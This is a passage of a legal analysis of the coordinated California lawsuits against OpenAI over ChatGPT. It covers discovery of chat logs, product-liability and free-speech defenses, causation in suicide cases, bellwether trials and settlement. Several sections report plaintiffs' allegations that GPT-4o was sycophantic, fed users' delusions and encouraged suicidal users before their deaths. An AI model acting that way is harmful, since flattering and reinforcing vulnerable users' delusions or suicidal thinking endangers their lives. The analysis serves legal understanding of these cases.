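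To handle that volume, the two sides need rules on electronic records, called an ESI (electronically stored information) protocol. It typically covers which employees' accounts the company must search, which dates and search terms it must use, and what format it must deliver the results in. In the lawsuits over the January 2025 Eaton fire near Los Angeles, lawyers for residents and for the utility Southern California Edison signed a proposed *Order for Entry of ESI Discovery Protocol* (2025) about four months after the fire.

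GPT-4o's answers depended on the version of the model, OpenAI's background instructions to it and whatever it had saved about the user. An expert who wanted to repeat one of Brooks's conversations would need all three as they were in May 2025. A later court order cannot recover anything OpenAI has not kept.

A protective order limits who can see confidential material and what they can use it for. The *Stipulated Proposed Protective Order* in California's coordinated social media cases, JCCP 5255, offers a model. It covers only material that the law already treats as confidential. It applies to every case that joins the group later and to cases that eventually return to their home courts, and liaison counsel must tell new parties about their obligations. With a similar order, OpenAI could produce its safety tests once, without negotiating confidentiality again each time a new family sued.

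To collect evidence about each plaintiff, judges in mass torts often use a plaintiff fact sheet, a standard questionnaire that each plaintiff answers under oath. A ChatGPT version would probably ask when the user used the chatbot, on which accounts, what diagnoses and treatment they had, and which doctors and relatives knew them well. Plaintiffs usually also sign forms that let the defendant collect medical records. A judge can require a similar fact sheet from the defendant, which here could cover a user's chat logs, saved memories and moderation scores.

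Fact sheets let a judge postpone expensive case-specific discovery in most cases. In the federal social media litigation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Case Management Order No. 10* (2024) called for two pools of at least 12 cases each for further discovery, one for personal injury suits and one for school district suits. A pool of 12 would include more than a third of the ChatGPT cases, so Schulman could reasonably choose fewer.

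Schulman may already have adopted some of these measures, but as of early December 2026, no discovery order of his appears to be public. The closest thing to one is his August warning to the plaintiffs' lawyers to avoid duplicating work.

### Twenty company witnesses in eight cases

The petitioners estimated that preparing the eight original cases for trial would take depositions of at least 20 company witnesses, 15 experts and 25 lay witnesses. These figures are rough, since the petitioners also predicted depositions of "dozens" of experts in the same sentence.

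Suppose all 20 company witnesses know something relevant to every case. If the lawyers in each of the eight cases question every witness separately, there will be 160 depositions. If each witness testifies once for the whole group, there will be 20. For the 33 cases that The San Francisco Focal counted, there would be 660 depositions without coordination and 20 with it.

The real saving on the first eight cases would be much smaller, because the lawyers who filed the petition already handled seven of them. They could have arranged one deposition per witness for all seven, and Edelson could have held another for the Raines. That makes 40 depositions, so coordination would save 20. The benefit grows as other firms bring cases.

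The number of witnesses will also change. An employee who dealt with Brooks's complaint to customer support has little relevant testimony for the case brought by Amaurie Lacey's father. Newer plaintiffs will want witnesses who were not on the original list. First County Bank needs witnesses from Microsoft, and the Habibs may need witnesses who worked on later models.

Each shared deposition is also likely to be longer. California's Code of Civil Procedure normally limits the questioning of a witness to seven hours, but the limit generally doesn't apply in complex cases. Questioning an OpenAI engineer for three days would still be less work than holding eight separate one-day depositions, but it would be more than an eighth of the work.

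Coordination saves less on the other witnesses. One expert could explain to every jury how chatbots produce their answers, but a psychiatrist who examines Jacob Irwin is useful only in his case. The 25 lay witnesses average about three per case, and hardly any of them would have had to testify twice without coordination. Three also seems low, since Adam Raine's parents alone make two and OpenAI has shown an interest in many more people who knew him.

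### The Raines' memorial records and Adam's chats

OpenAI's October 2025 request for records of Adam's memorial services led to the best-known discovery dispute in these cases. Dupré's *OpenAI Makes Bizarre Demand of Family Whose Son Was Allegedly Killed*, which relied on the *Financial Times*, reports that the family's lawyers suggested OpenAI might go on to subpoena almost everyone in Adam's life. OpenAI did not reply when Dupré asked about the request.

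The records could have some legitimate use. A guest list would identify people who could describe Adam's state of mind, and eulogies might describe his relationship with his parents, which affects wrongful-death damages. But OpenAI could have asked his parents who knew him best, without collecting the name of every guest.

California law gives plaintiffs some protection. In *Britt v. Superior Court* (1978), people living near San Diego's airport sued over its operations, and the airport's operator demanded their complete medical histories. The California Supreme Court held that people who sue over an injury give up their privacy only on matters directly relevant to the case. Adam's suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT are clearly relevant, since OpenAI blames them for his death, but the demand for the guestbook is much harder to justify.

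No ruling on the request appears to be public. OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it seeks only information relevant to a case and its specific allegations. Schulman could now decide what OpenAI may ask about funerals, so families who sue later would not have to fight over it while grieving.

The Raines and OpenAI have also differed on privacy. When OpenAI answered their complaint in November 2025, it filed Adam's chat transcripts under seal. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). Another family might want every message kept private, so a protective order for the whole group has to allow both choices.

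### Who can get chat logs, and whether they still exist

First County Bank is in a harder position in its dispute with OpenAI over Soelberg's full chat history because it wants someone else's conversations. Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI separately, and its consent might remove any objection based on his privacy.

In the April 2026 stalking case, which is outside the coordinated group, Judge Kahn ordered OpenAI to hand over the chats of the plaintiff's ex-boyfriend. The plaintiff had also asked that OpenAI notify other potential victims identified in his logs, according to *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026). Because the ex-boyfriend was alive, his privacy was a stronger objection to disclosure than Soelberg's would be, but the alleged danger was also immediate.

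The biggest fight over ChatGPT logs is in New York, where newspapers and authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal MDL. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise delete. She reasoned that even short-lived data can be critical once litigation begins, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). A few days later, she refused to reconsider. The parties agreed to end the continuing duty as of 26 September 2025, but OpenAI kept the logs it had already set aside.

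That order may have accidentally saved evidence for the California families. Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Soelberg all died while it was in force, so chats they deleted in their last weeks may still exist. Adam Raine died a month before it began, and OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, so any that he deleted were probably already gone. The families would still need OpenAI's agreement or an order from Schulman to get the saved logs, because OpenAI kept them for a different case.

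Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million anonymized logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI replied that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order. The newspapers answered that their lawyers and experts had followed the confidentiality rules for two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. On 10 December, OpenAI filed updated objections to three of the court's orders (OpenAI, 2025).

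Despite the objections, Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, after removing details that could identify users. She also found that a witness OpenAI chose to testify for it was not properly prepared, and she granted a request for the journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes all three rulings. A badly prepared company witness would be a bigger problem in the California group, where one deposition may have to serve 33 cases.

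OpenAI's Gmail argument is weak against a family seeking its own child's chats. OpenAI relies on a "full reading" of Adam's history, Bloomberg Law reports, so it can hardly call the rest of the log irrelevant. But the plaintiffs may also want strangers' conversations, to show how often GPT-4o encouraged suicidal users. The privacy objection to that request would be stronger than in the copyright case, because messages about suicide are among the most sensitive that people send.

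### The cost of sharing a judge

Plaintiffs who sued early may have to wait for those who sued later. The Raines and OpenAI were already arguing over documents when the February stay barred discovery motions. Since then, the group of cases has nearly tripled in size and has needed a leadership team. The growth was expected, since OpenAI wrote in its February update that the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court they intended to file a number of new cases. Schulman could reduce the delay by letting older cases go ahead with individual discovery, such as medical records and depositions of relatives, while the co-leads and OpenAI negotiate over company files.

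The other drawback is that a mistaken ruling affects every case. Suppose OpenAI's safety staff discussed the risks of GPT-4o in emails to company lawyers. If Schulman rules that attorney-client privilege protects those emails, no plaintiff in the group can get them. With several judges, one might have ordered OpenAI to produce them. OpenAI runs the same risk, since a single ruling against it would give the emails to all 33 sets of plaintiffs.

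Decisions about the scope of discovery can hurt some plaintiffs more than others. A rule that OpenAI need only search files up to August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o, might suit the original eight cases, but it would exclude the months in which Mathias Habib had the conversations his father blames for Mathias's death. The Habibs could ask Schulman for an exception, but they would have to persuade him to revisit a question he had already decided. Challenging his decision would be difficult because the Court of Appeal seldom reviews discovery disputes before trial.

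### Sharing evidence with the federal cases

Lawyers in the federal suits have no automatic right to the California group's files. The protective order in the social media cases, for instance, defines the litigation as the cases in JCCP 5255, including any added later. Schulman could approve a broader order that lets federal plaintiffs' lawyers use the same documents if they accept the same confidentiality rules. OpenAI might welcome this, since it would otherwise have to produce and argue over the same files several times.

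*Lyons*, the federal suit over Soelberg's suicide, is the best candidate for shared discovery because Lyons and the bank both need Soelberg's chats and evidence about how GPT-4o responded to delusions. The lawyers could depose each OpenAI witness once for both courts, with separate time for questions about the killing and the suicide.

The Tumbler Ridge cases overlap with the group more narrowly, in that their plaintiffs and Karen Enneking all need OpenAI's rules on when human reviewers should contact the authorities. Edelson's firm has clients in both courts, so it may see those rules in one court while a protective order stops it from using them in the other.

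The copyright litigation is less useful to these plaintiffs. Its logs do not identify users, so a family could not find a relative's conversations in them, and Brockman's journal may contain little about GPT-4o's safety.

Federal judges also do not have to follow Schulman's rulings on privilege. They are more likely to reach the same answer in *Lyons* than in the copyright cases, because the claims in *Lyons* rest on state law, so California's privilege rules should apply. Federal privilege law applies in the copyright cases. If OpenAI's internal documents come out in open court at any of these trials, lawyers in the other cases can read them.

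## Legal challenges, first trials and settlement

OpenAI has several legal arguments that could end some or all of the claims without a trial, and Schulman can now decide each of them for all 33 cases. As of early December 2026, no demurrer, hearing or ruling on these arguments in his court appears to be public. On 1 December, KQED wrote that the families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

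A demurrer can remove a claim from every case at once, but it can't settle the facts, because the judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. OpenAI has already answered the Raines' original complaint, which defendants normally do instead of filing a demurrer. It can still raise the same objections later in a motion for judgment on the pleadings.

### Whether ChatGPT is a product

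Strict liability applies only to products. If ChatGPT isn't one, the plaintiffs lose their strict-liability claims for defective design and failure to warn, and have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The San Francisco Focal reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT is a service. The families answer that they are suing over design decisions. Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center says those decisions put "emotional intimacy over safety."

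Older cases under California law support both sides. In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen* (1985), the Court of Appeal treated an aviation chart as a product after a plane crashed into a hill that the chart did not show. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software might be one if it fails to work as designed. An answer from ChatGPT about philosophy looks more like the book, while its memory settings look more like ordinary software.

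The closest chatbot ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in a Florida federal court over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Garcia alleged that the app was defective because it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

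The law professor Eric Goldman rejects this distinction in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that intangible things should never count as products. His objection is strongest against the ChatGPT plaintiffs' complaint about sycophancy, since a jury would have to read what GPT-4o wrote to judge whether it was too agreeable. It is weaker against the complaint that OpenAI turned on memory by default.

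Courts have also disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. The National Law Review contrasts two rulings from 2023. In *Jacobs v. Meta*, a California superior court judge dismissed a negligent design claim, reasoning that Facebook was more like a service than a product. Conway pointed out that the judge had not considered whether particular features, such as recommendation algorithms, might be products. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing the social media MDL, examined the platforms feature by feature and let some product claims continue.

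Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles took a third approach in JCCP 5255, California's coordinated social media cases. In October 2023 she rejected the product liability claims but allowed the plaintiffs to sue for ordinary negligence. None of these rulings binds Schulman. Kuhl's is probably the most useful to him, because she was also a California trial judge deciding the question for a large group of coordinated personal injury cases. If he agreed with her, the ChatGPT plaintiffs would lose their product liability claims, an important advantage, but could still go to trial for negligence.

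### Free speech and Section 230

A successful First Amendment defense would hurt the plaintiffs more, because it could defeat their negligence claims too. The defense is already at issue in a Florida case over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has urged the federal court to reject it.

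In *Garcia*, the defendants argued mainly that Character.AI's users had a right to receive its output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its customers' rights, much as the US Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law that discriminated against young men. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining which similarities mattered. She also cited an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had questioned whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to a language model.

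Goldman calls this clearly wrong, because speech is stringing words together. He thinks the court could reasonably ask who was speaking, but not whether there was speech. He also notes that Barrett was writing only for herself. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, published by the free-speech group FIRE, describes Conway's analysis as cursory. Conway refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025, and the case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

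The families may not need to win this argument. California's appeals courts have sometimes allowed people to sue over words that contributed to a death. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the station from liability.

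OpenAI would prefer the court to follow *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which the parents of a 19-year-old blamed Ozzy Osbourne's songs for his suicide. The Court of Appeal rejected their suit because the songs were protected speech and the death was not reasonably foreseeable. But the judges stressed that Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier and was not interacting with any particular listener. ChatGPT allegedly exchanged messages with Zane Shamblin for hours immediately before he died. That difference gives his parents a good argument against applying *McCollum*, although OpenAI can reply that no one at the company intended him to kill himself.

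Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, a separate defense, generally prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. Social media companies have used it successfully against claims about users' posts, and AI companies may try it too, according to the National Law Review.

Section 230 fits ChatGPT poorly because OpenAI's own model writes the replies. OpenAI could argue that the model builds them from its users' prompts and from text that other people wrote. But the statute does not protect a company from claims about content it helped create. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he didn't think Section 230 was the right framework for AI. Conway did not decide in *Garcia* whether it applied.

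### Suicide, misuse and causation

OpenAI argued that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT. Jay Edelson objected that the company was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Causation is harder to prove in suicide cases than in most injury cases. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California Court of Appeal decision, someone who intentionally causes serious mental distress can be liable if that distress is a substantial factor in a suicide. If the defendant was only careless, the suicide usually breaks the chain of causation when the person who died understood the act and could have resisted the impulse.

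That rule could affect the families differently. Joe Ceccanti's widow can argue that he had lost touch with reality, so his death was not an independent choice. OpenAI is more likely to argue that Joshua Enneking understood what he was doing. His mother would then need evidence that he could not control the impulse, or a ruling that the old distinction doesn't apply to a product that allegedly helped him end his life. The rule doesn't apply to Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin and the other surviving plaintiffs, but they still have to prove that ChatGPT caused their delusions.

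OpenAI can also argue that it had no duty to prevent a suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim against pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man. It largely limited the duty to prevent suicide to those with a special relationship to the patient, such as psychiatrists and hospitals. The ChatGPT families can reasonably reply that they accuse OpenAI of making the danger worse, not just of failing to rescue someone. Conway accepted a similar argument in *Garcia*. She found no custody or comparable control that would create a special duty to Sewell, but held that the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control it.

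A 2025 California law, AB 316, also bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, linked it to cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide."

The law, California Civil Code section 1714.46, will probably matter less to these cases than that quotation suggests. It still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, which are the defenses OpenAI has used against the Raines. It took effect on 1 January 2026, after the events in the original eight suits, so OpenAI may argue that it doesn't apply to them. The plaintiffs can answer that the law only limits what a defendant may argue in court.

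AB 316 would help the plaintiffs more if OpenAI argued that no one could have controlled what GPT-4o wrote. Engineers do not program a language model's answers line by line, and the National Law Review suggests that this makes it harder to identify a defect or a safer design. Under AB 316, OpenAI could not use the model's unpredictability to claim that the model alone was responsible. It could still argue that a particular answer was unforeseeable, and Schulman may have to decide how to distinguish the two arguments.

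Even if OpenAI loses on causation, a jury can reduce the damages by the user's share of the fault. If jurors valued a family's loss at $10 million and put 30% of the blame on the person who died, the award would fall to $7 million. This gives OpenAI a reason to present evidence about a user's earlier mental health and about warnings the user ignored, even if that evidence can't defeat the case.

First County Bank has the hardest causation argument, because another person, Suzanne Adams's son, killed her. OpenAI is seeking dismissal of one of the Florida State University shooting cases, arguing that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It could make much the same argument about Adams's son. The bank's best response is that he had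 allegedly spent hundreds of hours telling ChatGPT that he suspected her and others.

### Altman's and Microsoft's liability

A chief executive is not automatically liable for everything the company does. But in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Assn.* (1986), the California Supreme Court held that directors can be personally liable for harm they helped to cause. In that case, a condominium board had ordered a resident to disconnect the outdoor lights she had installed after a burglary, and an intruder attacked her the first night they were off.

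The plaintiffs therefore emphasize what Altman allegedly did himself, especially moving up GPT-4o's launch and overruling staff who wanted more safety testing. His lawyers could reply that these were corporate decisions and that he did not know they would endanger any particular user. They could cite the social media MDL, where Gonzalez Rogers dismissed claims against Mark Zuckerberg in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not tied him closely enough to Meta's alleged concealment of risks. Altman's alleged role in a specific launch is a more direct connection, if the plaintiffs can prove it.

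*Garcia* helps the plaintiffs less on this point than their lawyers have suggested. Conway denied the request by Character.AI's founders for dismissal, but she gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence about jurisdiction and allowed the founders to ask again. She did not decide whether they were liable. The Tech Justice Law Project nevertheless wrote that the founders were subject to the Florida court's jurisdiction because of their personal involvement in the product. The founders' objection to jurisdiction would be of little use to Altman, because he lives in California.

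The ruling may be more useful against Microsoft. Conway let Garcia proceed against Google partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of Character.AI, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and cloud computing suited to the company's needs. The claim that Google aided and abetted wrongdoing also survived, because Google's own researchers had allegedly identified dangers in an earlier model. First County Bank can compare this with Microsoft's alleged approval of GPT-4o despite the shortened safety tests, but it would have to show more than carelessness to prove aiding and abetting.

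### From legal rulings to a first trial

If the main claims survive, the next major dispute will probably be over expert testimony. Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California judges must exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation or unsound reasoning.

The effect of excluding an expert's opinion depends on how many cases rely on it. Testimony on whether chatbots can cause psychosis at all could be important to Brooks, Irwin, Darian DeCruise and many later plaintiffs, so several cases could fail if Schulman excluded it. Excluding an opinion that ChatGPT caused one man's psychosis would mainly affect his own case, which he may still be able to support with his medical records.

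A California coordination trial judge has several ways to organize the trials:

- **Separate trials.** Each family presents its whole case to its own jury. This gives the most attention to individual circumstances but repeats the evidence about OpenAI.
- **Bellwether trials.** Schulman tries a few cases first, so that both sides can see how juries respond. The verdicts do not decide the remaining cases.
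- **One issue first.** A jury could decide whether OpenAI was negligent in launching GPT-4o before anyone heard evidence about a particular death. OpenAI might instead ask for causation first, hoping to end a case without a long trial over its conduct.
- **Return to the home court.** Schulman could finish the common work and let a Los Angeles judge try the Shamblins' case there.

Trying a single issue first would be difficult because jurors can hardly decide what warning OpenAI should have given without knowing who needed it. A warning about suicide, for example, might not have helped someone with delusions of scientific discovery. Full trials of a few well-chosen cases seem more practical.

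Plaintiffs usually want the first trials to involve sympathetic people and strong documents, while defendants look for cases where the injury has other likely causes. The Raines' case involves their 16-year-old son, extensive chat records and a complaint about OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI would point to his earlier suicidal thoughts. Both sides would learn more about the whole group of cases from one suicide case and one delusion case than from two suicide cases. The First County Bank case could test liability to third parties.

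No trial date appears to be public for any of the 33 cases, and no order giving the Raines priority appears to be public either. Filing first does not entitle them to the first trial. California gives preference to certain plaintiffs, including some who are over 70 and in poor health, some who have a terminal illness, and children under 14 in injury and death cases. Other plaintiffs can ask the judge for an early date in the interests of justice. The Raines have a decent argument for one because theirs is the oldest case and discovery had begun before the February stay. Their case must generally go to trial within five years of filing, or by August 2030, plus time lost to stays.

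### The social media cases as a model

JCCP 5255 shows how long this can take. Lawyers began filing the Los Angeles suits in 2022, alleging that platforms such as Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat had harmed young people's mental health. Kuhl was managing the coordinated cases by early 2023. The plaintiffs put their common allegations in a master complaint, which the companies challenged along with three individual complaints.

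| Stage | Social media cases, JCCP 5255 | ChatGPT cases, JCCP 5431 |
|---|---|---|
| Early suits | 2022 | August 2025 |
| Coordination | By early 2023 | 3 February 2026 |
| First major ruling on the claims | October 2023 | None public by early December 2026 |
| First jury selection | January 2026 | No public date |
| First verdict | March 2026 | None |

In her October 2023 ruling, Kuhl also refused to dismiss the negligence claims on Section 230 or First Amendment grounds. She reasoned that the companies' features could harm children regardless of which posts they saw. The first verdict came about 29 months later. If Schulman ruled in January 2027 and his cases then moved at the same speed, the first ChatGPT verdict would come in June 2029. It could well come sooner, because he has far fewer cases and can learn from Kuhl's work.

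The first trial was *K.G.M. v. Meta*, which Kuhl chose from a small pool of possible bellwethers that both sides had prepared in detail. K.G.M., a young woman from California, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that compulsive use had contributed to depression and suicidal thoughts. In November 2025 Kuhl refused to end the case without a trial, leaving jurors to decide whether the platforms' design had harmed K.G.M.

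Snap and TikTok settled with K.G.M. in January 2026, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. Opening statements began on 9 February, and the jury reached its verdict on 25 March. It found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta. It also awarded $3 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to $6 million. Both companies disputed the verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal.

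A New Mexico jury also found against Meta in March. The federal judge had scheduled her first bellwether trial for 15 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). The K.G.M. verdict in Los Angeles did not decide the thousands of other suits, and the lawyers soon argued over how to try the next two.

Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reports that the lawyer for the second and third bellwether plaintiffs asked to combine their trials. A lawyer for Meta objected that the two were "fundamentally different cases." A joint trial would spare the court from hearing the same executives and experts twice. But it could harm the defendants, because jurors who hear about two injured children may conclude that the product is dangerous even if the evidence in each case is weak.

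The ChatGPT lawyers could easily have the same argument. The *K.G.M.* trial lasted about six weeks from opening statements to verdict. At that rate, trying all 33 ChatGPT cases one after another would take almost four years. Brooks and Irwin might suit a joint trial, since both allegedly came to believe in false scientific discoveries over a few weeks in spring 2025. Combining Brooks with the Raines would be much harder to justify, because jurors would have to keep a surviving adult's delusions separate from a teenager's suicide and would need different evidence about causation for each.

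*K.G.M.* is most clearly relevant to the negligence claims in the ChatGPT cases. The plaintiff won even though Kuhl had rejected strict product liability, so a similar ruling from Schulman would not necessarily prevent large awards. The verdict also suggests that jurors can blame the design of an online service for psychological harm, even when the plaintiff has had other difficulties in her life.

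Section 230 should be less of an obstacle for the ChatGPT plaintiffs than it was for K.G.M. Meta and YouTube mainly distribute other people's material, so her lawyers had to separate the effects of features such as endless scrolling from the effects of posts and videos. ChatGPT writes its own replies, which will also make it harder for the plaintiffs to separate their claims from the words themselves. If a court decides that those words are protected speech, Kuhl's distinction between features and posts may not save the claims.

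The evidence of injury is also different. K.G.M. could tell the jury about her years of social media use herself. Adam Raine, Amaurie Lacey and the others who died cannot testify, but their families may have records of nearly everything they and ChatGPT wrote to each other. Jurors can see what the chatbot wrote just before a death, which is more specific than evidence about the effects of years of scrolling. They will also see every time it suggested a crisis line. *K.G.M.* did not involve a death, so it does not show how a California jury would decide what caused a suicide.

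### Whether coordination leads to settlement

The Character.AI cases, which the petitioners' own lawyers worked on, are a counterexample to the petitioners' claim that mass torts almost always settle only after a court has grouped them. The petitioners noted in their memorandum, in the San Francisco Superior Court's file, that those cases were pending in separate federal courts in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. In January 2026, before Murphy had ruled on the ChatGPT petition, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and several other families' suits, although no MDL or California coordinated proceeding had brought those cases together.

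Federal MDL judges send only a small share of cases back for trial, a figure that supporters of coordination sometimes cite. The rest include cases that judges dismissed or plaintiffs dropped. Most civil suits never reach a jury, whether or not they are grouped, and the figure can't show how many MDL cases would have settled anyway.

The social media cases suggest that an approaching trial does more to prompt settlement than grouping cases does. Kuhl had managed those cases for about three years when Snap and TikTok settled with K.G.M., just as K.G.M.'s trial was due to begin. Meta settled claims by state attorneys general in August 2026, five months after the March verdicts. The timing doesn't prove that the verdicts caused Meta's settlement, but they gave both sides better information about what a jury might do.

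Coordination can help produce that information. It lets lawyers compare cases using the same evidence and lets a judge bring a few of them to trial. It also gives OpenAI one group of lead lawyers to negotiate with. But it doesn't show how many people will sue next year, and the company may hesitate to pay 33 plaintiffs generously if the payments would attract hundreds more. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that Meta's settlement may have "whetted the appetite" of state attorneys general, eight of whom sued OpenAI two months later.

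The main objection to a group settlement is that it can obscure the differences between individual cases. Lawyers often divide a large sum using a points system based on facts such as age, diagnosis and length of use. They could compare two deaths by suicide fairly easily this way, but would struggle to compare Amaurie Lacey's death with Hannah Madden's debts, or to put a value on Paul Hebert's complaint that OpenAI ignored his warnings. Families with the strongest evidence could subsidize weaker claims.

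The 2007 settlement over the painkiller Vioxx shows how much pressure such a deal can put on claimants to accept. Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion but could withdraw unless at least 85% of eligible claimants joined. Participating lawyers had to recommend the offer to all their clients, and the agreement called on them to stop representing those who refused, as far as legal ethics allowed.

California requires informed written consent from each client when one lawyer settles several clients' claims together. This protects a family's right to refuse a settlement, but it doesn't provide the money or lawyers to continue alone. It also doesn't guarantee a public account of what happened, since settlement terms are often confidential. The changes to ChatGPT that the plaintiffs want would be easier to offer to the whole group, because OpenAI could agree to them without admitting that GPT-4o was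 defective.

OpenAI could also settle one case at a time. If a bellwether looked especially risky for the company, it could offer that family enough to avoid a trial, as Snap and TikTok apparently did with K.G.M. The next jury might then hear a weaker case, and its verdict would lower the value of the remaining cases. Schulman can reduce this risk by preparing several cases for trial at once, so that another strong case is ready if the first settles.
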